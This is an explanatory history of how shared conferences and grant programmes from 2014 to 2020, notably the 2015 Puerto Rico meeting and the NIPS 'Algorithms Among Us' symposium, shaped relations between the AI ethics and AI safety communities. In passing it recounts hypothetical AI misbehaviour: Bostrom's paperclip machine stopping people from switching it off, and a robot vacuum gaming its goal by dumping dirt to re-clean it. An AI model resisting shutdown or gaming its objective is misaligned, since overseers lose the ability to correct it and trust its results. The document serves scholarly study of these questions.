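# How shared conferences and panels affected the split between AI ethics and AI safety, 2014 to 2020

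## The two research communities and the question about their joint events

AI ethics and AI safety both study how artificial intelligence (AI) affects society and how to make those effects good. Researchers and advocates in AI ethics work mainly on present harms such as bias, surveillance, labour conditions and lack of accountability. Researchers and funders in AI safety work mainly on accidents, misaligned goals (a system pursuing something other than what its makers wanted) and loss of control in increasingly capable AI. By the 2020s the two communities were on poor terms. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just joined OpenAI to work on safety, told an audience in 2022 that they "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, considered the remark exaggerated but truer than one might wish.

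Yet between 2014 and 2020, members of both groups sometimes spoke at joint events, meaning conferences, workshops or panels whose programmes covered both present harms and risks from far more capable AI. Topics typically ranged from job loss and unreliable or biased systems to human extinction, and organisers often divided them into "near-term" issues with existing AI and "long-term" issues with future, much more capable AI. Did these events drive the two groups apart, bring them together, or have little effect? The answer depends a good deal on how close the groups were to begin with.

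### Four concerns in 2013 and 2014

In September 2013, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that about 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers first judged whether existing computer-controlled equipment, given enough data, could do every task in each of 70 occupations, based on task descriptions in a US Department of Labor database. They then trained a statistical classifier on those 70 yes-or-no labels, using nine measures of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each job demands. The classifier gave all 702 occupations in the study a probability of automation. The 47% of workers counted as high risk were those in occupations with a probability above 0.7.

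When Frey and Osborne hid half of the labels, the classifier recovered them well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the labels were consistent with the nine measures, but not that they were right. The paper gives the timing only as "perhaps a decade or two". In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) later complained that readers had mistaken the figure, an estimate of what was technically possible, for a forecast of an employment apocalypse. By then, rival studies had put the share at 9% and 14%.

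Research on bias was smaller and more scattered. Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, searched for 2,184 full names on two websites that carried Google's ads. First names given mostly to black babies brought up ads suggesting an arrest record in 81 to 86% of searches on one site and 92 to 95% on the other. Names given mostly to white babies did so in 23 to 29% and 0 to 60% of searches, respectively. The ads appeared whether or not the advertiser had an arrest record for the name. Sweeney could not determine whether the advertiser, Google's software or the people who clicked on the ads were responsible. That uncertainty is a large part of why accountability became a subject alongside bias.

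*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) had proposed a formal definition under which a classifier is fair if it treats similar individuals similarly. Someone still has to choose how to measure similarity for each task, and most of the moral argument is about that choice. At a 2013 conference on algorithms at New York University, Moritz Hardt, one of the paper's authors, had the job of presenting what computer scientists had done about unfair and opaque algorithms in finance. In *Occupy algorithms* (2013), he admitted that this was hard because he knew of so little such work.

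The following year he and Solon Barocas organised a one-day workshop in Montreal called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning. NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the organisers' announcement, took its cue from a White House report of 2014 that had warned of "encoding discrimination in automated decisions". Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who blogs as mathbabe, was delighted in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) that the workshop existed at all. In 2011, she wrote, these questions had been on nobody else's radar as far as she knew. (Not quite: Dwork and colleagues' paper dates from that year, and Hardt credits Friedman and Nissenbaum with a taxonomy of computer bias in 1996.)

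Reliability means whether a system does what its builders intended, including under unusual conditions. To check for this, computer scientists had long used formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. At the Montreal workshop, Ed Felten and Josh Kroll applied a related idea to accountability. According to mathbabe, they proposed an encrypted paper trail that would let anyone verify that an agency had applied the same algorithm to everybody. She also pointed out that proving officials followed a rule doesn't show that the rule is fair.

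All such proofs take the specification as given. Bias researchers doubted the specifications that banks and advertisers were using. The fourth concern, extinction, began with doubt about whether anyone could write an adequate specification for a very capable machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made that case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview that September, Bostrom (2014) said that most final goals a machine might have would lead to humanity's destruction if the machine were capable enough to achieve them fully. Even without malice, a machine whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would have reason to stop people from switching it off, and a use for the atoms in their bodies. Bostrom called this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

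The argument depends on AI becoming highly capable, but not on this happening soon. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit working on this problem, stressed the point in December 2014 in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He wrote that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted work to start at once because they thought the preparation would take decades. He also reported a survey in which leading AI scientists gave "existential catastrophe" an average probability of 8%. Some people found that figure alarming, and others found it reassuring.

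### The warnings of 2014

The extinction argument reached the general public within about eight months, mostly through famous people who did not work on AI. On 1 May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a warning in The Independent, under the heading *Stephen Hawking*, prompted by a Johnny Depp film. They placed autonomous weapons in the near term, economic upheaval in the medium term and machines beyond human control further ahead. In August the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* reports that readers shared the post thousands of times. In October he told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" and that its builders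 were "summoning the demon". *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) also reports his less quoted call for international regulation in the same speech.

In December Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's report, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, described the loss of millions of jobs in the short term and, in the next sentence, Musk's warning of an existential threat in the longer term.

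So the topics of the later joint events had already appeared in print in 2014, in the same order, except for discrimination. Neither the physicists' article nor the BBC report mentions it, although the Montreal workshop took place in the same month as Hawking's interview. But Nerlich (2023) found in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* that English-language news coverage of the subject increased markedly only from around 2017.

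### Before there were two camps

Hardly anyone in 2014 would have described themselves as belonging to one of two opposed communities. The best evidence is a small programme on the effects of future technology that the Oxford Martin School funded from 2011 to 2015, with Bostrom as founding director. In *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, the school presents two works as the programme's selected research: the 47% paper, which is the most cited estimate of a present-day economic harm, and *Superintelligence*, the most cited book on extinction. The programme also co-hosted the workshop behind the 47% paper, and Frey and Osborne thank Bostrom for his suggestions, along with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Anders Sandberg and others who worked on existential risk.

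But this evidence is about jobs and extinction, and the fairness researchers had different colleagues. Hardt's New York conference drew anthropologists, historians, sociologists and legal scholars, and the Montreal workshop included people who worked with civil rights groups in Washington. O'Neil missed the first two talks at the Montreal workshop because of cancelled flights, but none of the talks she describes dealt with superintelligence. No well-known fairness researcher appears among the people whom Frey and Osborne thank. The fairness researchers and those concerned with superintelligence may have been undivided only because they did not yet know each other, in which case there were no ties for a conference to break.

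Many people also fit neither label. A labour economist counting automatable jobs is not obviously doing AI ethics or AI safety, and neither is a cryptographer designing audit trails. Aaronson said he had thought until 2022 that the two terms were more or less synonyms. He was new to the field, so his impression is weak evidence of how insiders felt, but it suggests that a well-informed computer scientist could go through the whole period without noticing a feud. Applying the two labels to 2014 is therefore partly hindsight and makes the early split look clearer than it was.

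### Three hypotheses

Joint events may have sharpened a rivalry between the two fields. Häggström describes the mechanism with a simple model in which the attention and money available for thinking about the consequences of AI are fixed, so whatever one field gains, the other loses. A shared programme would make the losses visible, since attendees can see who gives the keynote and which subject makes the headlines. Such competition encourages the distraction argument, the claim that attention to existential risk takes attention, money or political will from present harms. If this hypothesis is right, complaints should cluster after particular events and cite them, and attendees should become less friendly towards the other group than similar people who did not attend.

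The events may instead have built coalitions. In Häggström's model, the pool need not be fixed, because interest in one field can raise interest in the whole subject, and some of it spills over to the neighbouring field. People who meet can also discover that they want the same audit rule or research grant. If so, attendees from different groups should go on to write papers together, invite one another back and sign joint texts, more often with people they met at the event than with people they already knew.

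The third hypothesis is that the events mattered little compared with other causes, such as separate funders, separate journals and conferences, and advances in the technology. If so, attendees and non-attendees should drift in the same direction at the same speed, and the turning points should not coincide with the conferences.

These hypotheses can all be true at once for different people. An invitation-only meeting might make allies of the forty people who attend and annoy a few hundred who weren't invited. Some evidence also fits more than one hypothesis. A joint statement could be a sign of a coalition, or it may have changed nobody's behaviour because its drafters got the signatures by leaving out everything in dispute.

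### Four modes of engagement

That last difficulty requires finer terms than "together" and "apart", which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) provide in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They rate a piece of work on engagement, meaning how directly it addresses the other field's positions, and on integration, meaning how far it joins the concerns of both fields in one framework. Rating each as high or low gives four modes. They built the scheme to sort research papers, nearly all of which turned out to be disengaged, but several of their examples come from conferences and the others are easy to apply there.

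| Mode | Engagement | Integration | How it would look at a conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | A speaker tells the audience that the other group's subject is a fantasy, or a sideshow, and questions its motives |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | A speaker avoids any comparison of the two agendas and answers a question about it with "let's stick to the technical work" |
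| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | Fairness has the morning panel and superintelligence the afternoon one; each side states its priorities and nobody asks which should come first |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Organisers stage a debate on the disagreement, then set both sides to draft one testing standard that covers biased and uncontrolled behaviour |

The "high" for compartmentalized coexistence reflects a limited kind of integration. The two subjects appear side by side, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the result as an appearance of unity without much substance. They also grant that it is useful, because groups that agree to set aside their disagreements can form a broad coalition and face a regulator together. Confrontation is useful too, because it can reveal whose evidence counts and who decides.

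Every joint event brings both communities to the same venue, so a mixed speaker list alone isn't enough to distinguish coexistence from bridging. The difference depends on what the speakers said to each other. Disengagement is even harder to identify. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they also score a paper as disengaged if it never mentions the other field. A researcher who talks for twenty minutes about credit scores and never mentions extinction may be refusing to engage with the other field, or she may just be keeping to her topic.

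### What the event records can show

Most of the surviving material on these events comes from the people who ran them, especially the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce existential risks, with Tegmark as its president. Its website also hosts records of other groups' meetings, including a panel held by Policy Exchange, a London think tank, with Russell, Bostrom and Osborne among the speakers. That record describes the speakers as "the world's leading authorities on AI". Such records are good evidence of who was on stage but poor evidence of who declined, whom the organisers never thought of inviting, and whether anyone left angry.

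Slides have the same weakness, because they don't record what the audience said. Osborne and Frey's slides on the institute's site, also titled *The Future of Employment*, open with the claim that algorithms "offer decisions free from human heuristics and biases", next to a study of Israeli judges who were more lenient after a meal. Sweeney's results are evidence against that claim. If someone in the audience said so, that would have been a small piece of critical bridging.

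Some meetings were closed. Others ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what they heard but not who said it. The rule may well have made people franker, but it also hides which community a remark came from, the detail a historian of the split most needs. Later recollections fill part of the gap, but hindsight and loyalty shape them. Häggström, for example, says openly that his heart is on the safety side.

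Nobody randomly assigned researchers to attend these events, so there is no control group. People who accept an invitation to a mixed programme are probably already friendlier to the other side, so later cooperation among them will tend to make the event look more effective than it was. Written complaints tend to make it look less effective, since an irritated guest is more likely to publish an essay than a contented one. The closest substitute for an experiment is to compare how attendees' behaviour changed after a meeting with how it changed among colleagues with similar interests who did not attend.

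## Who was invited to the Puerto Rico conference of 2015, and what it produced

On 24 May 2014, three weeks after Hawking, Tegmark, Wilczek and Russell published their warning, the Future of Life Institute introduced itself with a public panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The actor Alan Alda moderated. The event page, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of Technology* (2014), lists five speakers and their subjects. George Church was to speak on synthetic biology and Ting Wu on personal genetics. Andrew McAfee, an MIT researcher and co-author of a bestseller on automation and work, was to speak on "economic bounty and disparity". Wilczek's subject was near-term AI and autonomous weapons. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was to speak on long-term AI and the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding.

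The panel's topics included both jobs and extinction, but under the milder terms "disparity" and "singularity", which don't mean quite the same things. The link to extinction is clearer in a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, which announced the evening as the opening event of an organisation dedicated to reducing existential risk. The notice also names Alda, Church, Wilczek and Tallinn as board members of that organisation. Since four of the six people on stage were hosts, the panel is better evidence of how the organisation's own circle saw the subject than of two communities meeting.

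### Three days in San Juan

The institute's first conference, The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges, ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) contains the programme. The scientific organising committee had eleven members. Nine came from AI, including three founders of the company DeepMind, and the other two were the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the physicist Tegmark. There was a session on law and ethics, but nobody from those fields was on the committee. Tallinn, the institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, all worried about extinction, provided the money and organisational support. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), which shared that worry, also lists itself as an organiser and as author of the technical agenda.

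The organizers nonetheless gave half of the program to other subjects. Saturday morning had one overview talk on each of four themes, and each theme then had three hours of short talks and panel discussion.

| Session | Speakers | Other panellists |
|---|---|---|
| Economic impact (Saturday afternoon) | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika, Michael Osborne | Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson, Robin Hanson, Scott Phoenix |
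| Human-level AI (Sunday morning) | Demis Hassabis, Dileep George, Tom Mitchell | Joscha Bach, Francesca Rossi, Richard Mallah, Richard Sutton |
| Intelligence explosion (Sunday afternoon) | Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk | Shane Legg, Murray Shanahan, Vernor Vinge, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Law and ethics (Monday morning) | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff, David Vladeck | Ryan Calo, Tom Dietterich, Kent Walker |

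The economic session was about how to get the benefits of AI while "minimizing unwanted side-effects on the labor market". Sunday morning's session covered whether, when and how human-level AI would arrive. The organisers asked participants to save questions about ethics and machines' goals for the afternoon. That session covered an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, and whether anyone could contain such a system or make it friendly. Monday's session began with how legislation could "best protect the AI industry and consumers", then moved to liability for self-driving cars, criminal uses of AI, and military and financial systems.

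In total, six hours covered the economy and the law, and six covered AI far more advanced than anything that existed. The time was divided less evenly among the four concerns of 2014. Job loss had three hours, and extinction had three, or six if the session on timing is included. Bias had no session, and neither did reliability, though Monday's questions included how to make autonomous systems do what people want.

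Nobody appears in more than one of the four themed sessions. Bostrom was not on the jobs panel, nor was Brynjolfsson on the intelligence explosion panel. Hanson, an economist with a research post at the Future of Humanity Institute, came closest to crossing over when he sat on the jobs panel. If the groups argued with each other, they most likely did so outside the sessions, because the programme set aside four and a half hours over two afternoons for "free play" and breakout groups on the beach.

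Most of what the participants said is lost. The organisers did not admit journalists and promised not to share anyone's talk or statements without permission, which is stricter than the Chatham House Rule they invoked. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), most speakers later posted their talks. The programme links to slides for 13 of the 17 talks, but not for those by Musk, Hassabis, Calo and Vladeck. Calo and Vladeck were the only lawyers to give talks, so the legal side of the meeting is the hardest to reconstruct.

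### The guest list

The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) contains biographies of 77 participants, and seven more people appear in the conference photograph. Judging by the main work each biography describes, 32 of the 77 were researchers or entrepreneurs in AI, computing or the brain sciences. Another 22 worked for organisations concerned with existential risk, had founded or run one, or did research on making superintelligent machines friendly. Eight came from law, ethics or philosophy and four from economics or business research. The other 11 were investors, executives, corporate policy staff and scientists from unrelated fields.

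People from existential risk work outnumbered those from economics, law and ethics combined by 22 to 12, even though the programme divided its hours evenly. Someone else would classify a few attendees differently. Hanson, for example, is counted among the 22 but could as easily be a fifth economist. No reasonable reclassification would remove the imbalance.

None of the 77 biographies mentions research on algorithmic discrimination, and none belongs to a representative of a trade union or civil rights organisation. A few people had related backgrounds. Vladeck had run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission and before that spent over 25 years at the litigation arm of Public Citizen, a public interest group. Calo, a law professor, wrote about privacy, drones and driverless cars. James Moor had helped found computer ethics with a paper in 1985, and Wendell Wallach had co-written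 a book on teaching robots right from wrong. Roff studied autonomous weapons. Howie Lempel had clerked at the American Civil Liberties Union's prison project, but he attended as an adviser on global catastrophic risk for a group of philanthropists.

Most of these people would count as ethicists by any standard, but their ethics was largely about how a machine should behave and who should be liable when it goes wrong. Sweeney's question of why searches for black-sounding names brought up ads for arrest records was part of a separate discussion.

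### Could the organisers have invited bias researchers?

The organisers of the Puerto Rico conference could have invited researchers who worked on fairness. The Montreal workshop had taken place only the month before, at a major machine learning conference, and its organisers and speakers were easy to find. Sweeney's study was almost two years old, and Dwork and colleagues' definition of fairness was older. Sweeney taught at Harvard, as did two of the guests in San Juan, Greene and the computer scientist David Parkes.

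There are still some excuses for the absence of fairness researchers. The field was tiny, as Hardt had admitted in 2013. Its members also usually called their subject algorithms or "big data" rather than AI, so an organiser listing AI experts might not have thought of them. The institute did not publish a list of invitations, so a fairness researcher may have been invited and declined.

The excuses are less convincing for the other absentees. Trade unions were long established by 2015, yet nobody spoke for workers at the session on the labour market. The speakers and overview lecturers on the economy were two management scholars, a McKinsey director and a machine learning researcher. Civil rights groups in Washington already had allies at the Montreal workshop. In both cases the organisers seem to have looked for people who studied the effects of AI rather than people who represented those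 affected.

The absence probably had intellectual consequences too. If Osborne repeated his slides' claim about unbiased algorithms when he was in San Juan, the guest list included nobody whose research would later test it.

### The open letter and the research priorities

The conference led to an open letter, published that January, which called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Its signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, according to the institute's press release that July (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The letter was based on a longer document, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They drafted the document with input from the conference guests and report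 that the letter received more than 8,000 signatures.

The document begins with short-term priorities, and the first of those is the economy. Russell and his co-authors ask which jobs automation will take first, what will happen to wages, and whether a basic income or changes to tax and education could help. They add that the resulting inequality may fall "along lines of race, class, and gender". Law and ethics come next, with questions on liability, autonomous weapons, privacy and the professional duties of computer scientists. The third group is computer science, and here reliability, which had no session in San Juan, gets four headings:

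- Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements doesn't also do things nobody wanted.
- Security means preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- Control means keeping people able to correct a system once it is running.

The difference between the first two matters for the split. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Russell and colleagues point out that a verified system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is wrong. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up. No proof can detect this problem, because nobody has a formal definition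 of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

This is nearly the bias researchers' complaint. A lender's classifier can meet its requirement to predict defaults accurately and still treat black applicants unjustly, because accuracy was the wrong requirement, or at least not enough. The definition of validity therefore already covered discrimination, but the short-term passage on validity discusses vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars and never mentions it. This is the clearest missed connection in the conference's output, and it might have been avoided if one or two people from Montreal had attended.

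Russell and colleagues defend the long-term priorities by arguing that few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance of human-level AI in the foreseeable future is negligible. In their view, even a small chance justifies a modest research budget, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They then return to verification, this time for systems that rewrite themselves.

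The argument allowed people who disagreed about timing to sign the same letter. The format also allowed this, since the document gives examples of worthwhile research without ranking jobs against superintelligence. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's terms, this looks like compartmentalized coexistence, at least for jobs, law and extinction. The 8,000 signatures are good evidence that the list as a whole offended few people in AI, but poor evidence that an economist who signed cared about self-modifying machines, or that a signer worried about those machines cared about economics.

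### What Musk's money paid for

On 15 January 2015 CSER, which counted Musk among its advisers, announced that he was giving $10 million for research. Most of it would go to technical work and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015). Musk gave the letter as his reason, saying "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". This account comes from the institute's own press release and may slightly overstate the letter's influence, since Musk had been warning about AI for months and had just spoken at the conference.

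The call for proposals, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gave a rough expected split of the funds: 50% for computer science, 20% for policy, 15% for law, ethics and economics combined, and 15% for education. It gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial even if it came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". Work on near-term problems also qualified for priority if it was likely to be an important first step towards long-term solutions. A project on biased credit scoring could perhaps have qualified, but its author would have had to argue that it was such a step. The sample questions covered liability, weapons, privacy and the labour market, but not discrimination.

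The institute chose 37 of the nearly 300 applicants. Musk's share of the first round was capped at $6 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project then attached to the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded (*Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015). The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarizes all 37 projects. The table sorts them by subject and shows how many of the lead investigators also appear in the conference biographies.

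| Subject of the grant | Grants | Led by a conference participant |
|---|---|---|
| Building, checking or aligning AI systems | 23 | 8 |
| Forecasts, strategy and policy for far more capable AI | 5 | 3 |
| Law, ethics, jobs, weapons and finance | 7 | 2 |
| Training for students | 2 | 1 |

The technical row includes up to four projects on giving machines moral rules, which some people would count as ethics. Even so, technical work made up about half of the grants or more. Dietterich, for example, proposed algorithms that would notice an unfamiliar situation, act cautiously and ask a human for help. Russell's project aimed to have machines infer people's goals from their behavior, while allowing for the fact that people often fail to achieve them.

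The seven social grants addressed substantive questions. Peter Asaro studied who is liable when an autonomous system breaks the law, and Roff studied what "meaningful human control" of a weapon means. Michael Webb, an economist at Stanford, studied a tension in tax policy. An economy may need more redistribution as it automates, but the taxes that pay for it discourage the human effort on which further progress depends. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, received $69,000 for a one-day summit on AI and the future of work. Only Webb's and Vardi's grants were mainly about jobs. None of the 37 summaries is about algorithmic discrimination.

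The social side looks even smaller when measured by money. One $1.5 million grant went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on long-term AI policy. That was about a fifth of the round and more than twenty times the cost of Vardi's summit. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced that the grant would help make the Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest of its kind. Public descriptions made the programme look more balanced. An abstract for a talk on the programme, AAAS's *The Future of AI* (2016), lists economic impact first among the research topics and AI safety technology last.

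The second round of grants was narrower than the first and offered less to economists and lawyers. When the institute awarded more of Musk's $10 million in 2018, its co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna contrasted the "diverse set of topics" of 2015 with a new focus on the safety and strategy of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like breadth (Future of Life Institute, 2018).

### What an invitation could and could not do

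Fourteen of the 37 lead investigators had been in San Juan, but attending may not have helped them win grants. The organisers had invited people who already worked on these subjects and would have applied anyway. Some also had older ties to the funders. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Daniel Dewey, who helped to run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of one of its analysts, and that five applicants had links to the Future of Humanity Institute. It later judged that eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and a major source of support for AI safety. It thought these recipients would probably have done similar work without the grants.

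Five of the seven social grants, however, went to people who are not in the conference biographies, so the open call reached people whom the guest list had missed, including an economist and several computer scientists. Because the rejected proposals are confidential, it is not known whether the call failed to reach fairness researchers, they did not apply, or the reviewers turned them down. Some applicants told Open Philanthropy that they found it unclear what kinds of research were eligible, and someone working on biased advertising had more reason than most to be unsure.

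The contact that San Juan most plausibly created was between mainstream AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence. Dietterich, Rossi and Parkes all attended and went on to lead grants. Dietterich was then president of the main American AI association, and Rossi was president of its international counterpart. The effects also spread slightly beyond the guests. According to Open Philanthropy, an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell then argued for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. The conference seems to have succeeded in building a coalition, but it was between AI safety and the rest of AI.

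The conference did less to connect research on jobs with research on extinction, since Osborne and Bostrom had known each other's work in Oxford for years. Roff and Wallach are better candidates for a new link between AI ethics and AI safety. Both attended, and both then received funding from the institute for work on weapons and on the control of autonomous machines.

Bias researchers were not in San Juan, so they could neither meet co-authors nor quarrel with anyone there. Any resentment could only have come from learning that the future of AI had been discussed for three days without them. Calo was an exception because he attended, giving the first talk and sitting on the last panel. He later criticised the attention that extinction receives, so if anyone at the conference tried to win him over, they did not succeed.

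## How programmes were divided into near-term and long-term sessions

Most joint events in 2015 and 2016 began with problems with existing AI, moved on to whether and when machines would match people, and ended with superintelligence. The Puerto Rico programme had followed the same order, except that law and ethics came last.

Putting near-term sessions before long-term ones is easy to defend, because the order is chronological, starts with what the audience already knows, and lets people who find superintelligence silly take part in the rest. But dividing the programme this way also changes what the disagreement seems to be about. Job loss and extinction differ in who gets hurt, how good the evidence is and which experts can help, while the labels "near-term" and "long-term" capture only the difference in timing. An economist then seems to care about the present and a safety researcher about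 the future, although neither need accept that description. The extinction argument does not require superintelligence to be near, and a parole algorithm in use today can affect a family for decades.

### Six hours in Montreal

The clearest example is Algorithms Among Us, a symposium on 10 December 2015 at NIPS, the machine learning conference that had hosted the fairness workshop a year earlier. Its organisers were the machine learning and robotics researchers Adrian Weller, Murray Shanahan and Michael Osborne (co-author of the 47% estimate). Conn (2015) announced in *NIPS Symposium 2015* that the Future of Life Institute was a co-sponsor. The organisers wanted researchers to think about "privacy, military robotics, employment, and liability". They also wanted to protect the field, which, according to Imperial College London's *Algorithms Among Us* (2015), had to join the public debate "so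 as not to become the victim of it", as genetic engineering had.

CSER's *Algorithms Among Us* (2015) contains the timetable, which had four and a half hours of sessions between 3pm and 9pm.

| Part | Talks | Panel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term issues (15:00) | Tom Dietterich, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ian Kerr (50 minutes) | Dietterich, Brynjolfsson, Kerr, Finale Doshi-Velez, Neil Lawrence, Cynthia Dwork (40 minutes) | 90 minutes |
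| Human-level AI (17:00) | None | Dietterich, Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Gary Marcus, Shane Legg (60 minutes) | 60 minutes |
| Longer-term issues (19:00) | Nick Bostrom, Percy Liang (40 minutes) | Dietterich, Dwork, LeCun, Ng, Legg, Bostrom, Liang, Richard Mallah (80 minutes) | 120 minutes |

Sessions on present problems took up a third of the total time but only 40 of the 180 minutes of panel discussion. Panels on subjects further in the future were given more time.

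Still, the Montreal event was more mixed than Puerto Rico, where nobody had appeared in more than one themed session. Five of the 13 panellists in Montreal sat on at least two panels. Dietterich sat on all three. Dwork, the first author of the 2011 definition of fairness, sat on both the near-term and the long-term panel, so a leading bias researcher now shared a stage with Bostrom. The organisers had not listed bias as a topic, though. The near-term panel was to cover "economic, legal and data issues (privacy and responsibility)", and perhaps military ones.

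All five people who sat on both panels were computer scientists. Brynjolfsson, the economist, and Kerr, a law professor, sat only on the afternoon panel, and Bostrom, the philosopher, sat only on the evening one. The economist and the philosopher therefore never shared a panel where they could debate which concerns should come first.

### What the panellists argued about

Two of the three attendees who wrote about the discussion, Ariel Conn and Viktoriya Krakovna, belonged to the Future of Life Institute. The institute had an interest in harmony, and Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, was impressed by "how often the participants agreed with each other". The third, Stephanie Hyland, was attending her first NIPS. In *NIPS 2015 by the day*, Hyland (2015) wrote that she was excited that the field was discussing its effects on society and glad to see a large crowd. She also detected an element of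 "self preservation", meaning that researchers wanted to protect machine learning's reputation.

The speakers agreed most about jobs. According to Conn, almost everyone on stage thought AI could damage the labour market. LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, was less worried and pointed out that the world had recovered from the job losses caused by the steam engine. Brynjolfsson and Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, replied that technology now changes much faster. Ng called unemployment "the biggest challenge". Bostrom was optimistic, saying that aristocrats, children and retirees have always managed to enjoy life without jobs.

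LeCun, Ng and Bostrom were not on the near-term panel. Unless they spoke from the audience, jobs must have come up again in the later sessions. Their opinions also don't divide into two camps. Ng was the most worried about jobs and among the least worried about superintelligence, and Bostrom was the reverse.

The middle panel, on human-level AI, was titled "if, how, and when?" Ng had once compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and on the panel he replaced Mars with Alpha Centauri. *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015) reports his argument that even the best forecasters cannot see five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Shanahan, the moderator, answered that if nobody can see past five years, nobody can rule out general AI in twenty. LeCun compared the remaining obstacles to mountains in fog,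 some visible and an unknown number hidden.

Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said that safety was "both overblown and underemphasized". He thought the media wrongly made the danger sound imminent, while the research problems got too little attention. He wanted work on keeping a system's goals stable, interrupting it and containing it. Ng said such work wasn't for him but that somebody should do it. Conn, writing for a safety organisation in late 2015, thought the main dispute was over when to start safety research, and that hardly anyone objected to it in principle. She still treated "ethics" and "safety" as nearly the same, illustrating Ng's support for safety research by quoting him as glad that others were "studying ethical parts of AI".

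The near-term and long-term labels fitted worst where panellists discussed specifications. Hyland's notes on the near-term panel record the point that people often don't know the right objective function, the quantity a system is meant to maximise, especially in ethics, so encoding a single system of values might be futile. She was fairly sure that the speaker was Lawrence, a machine learning professor at Sheffield. Someone else countered that methods exist for optimising an objective that may be slightly wrong. About three hours later, in the long-term session, the Stanford computer scientist Liang gave a talk called "On the Elusiveness of a Specification for AI". Judging by the title, it was about the same problem, but Lawrence was no longer on the panel.

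The organisers did better with interpretability, which is how well people can understand why a system produces a given output. Both communities have reasons to want it. A prisoner refused parole needs to know why in order to contest the decision, and a researcher worried about loss of control needs to know what a system has learned to pursue before it acts. Krakovna, a safety researcher, was working on interpretability at the time.

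The panellists disagreed over whether interpretability is worth having if it makes a system less effective. LeCun thought its main benefit was robustness, and argued that better transfer learning (reusing what a system learned on one task for another) should provide that without making systems less effective. Liang replied that researchers also have to explain to the rest of the world what their systems are doing. LeCun then questioned whether the supposedly transparent methods are transparent at all, giving the example of decision trees, which classify a case by a series of simple questions. Dwork said nobody could draw conclusions until they had a clearer definition of interpretability.

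LeCun treated interpretability as a route to reliability, while Liang treated it as part of accountability. Neither argument depends on when human-level AI will arrive. LeCun, Liang and Dwork sat together only on the long-term panel, so the exchange presumably took place there and depended on Dwork staying for the evening. It is a modest case of critical bridging because the panelists disagreed openly about a problem that both communities have, although Krakovna does not report anyone asking whose version should come first.

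### Public hopes and private worries in New York

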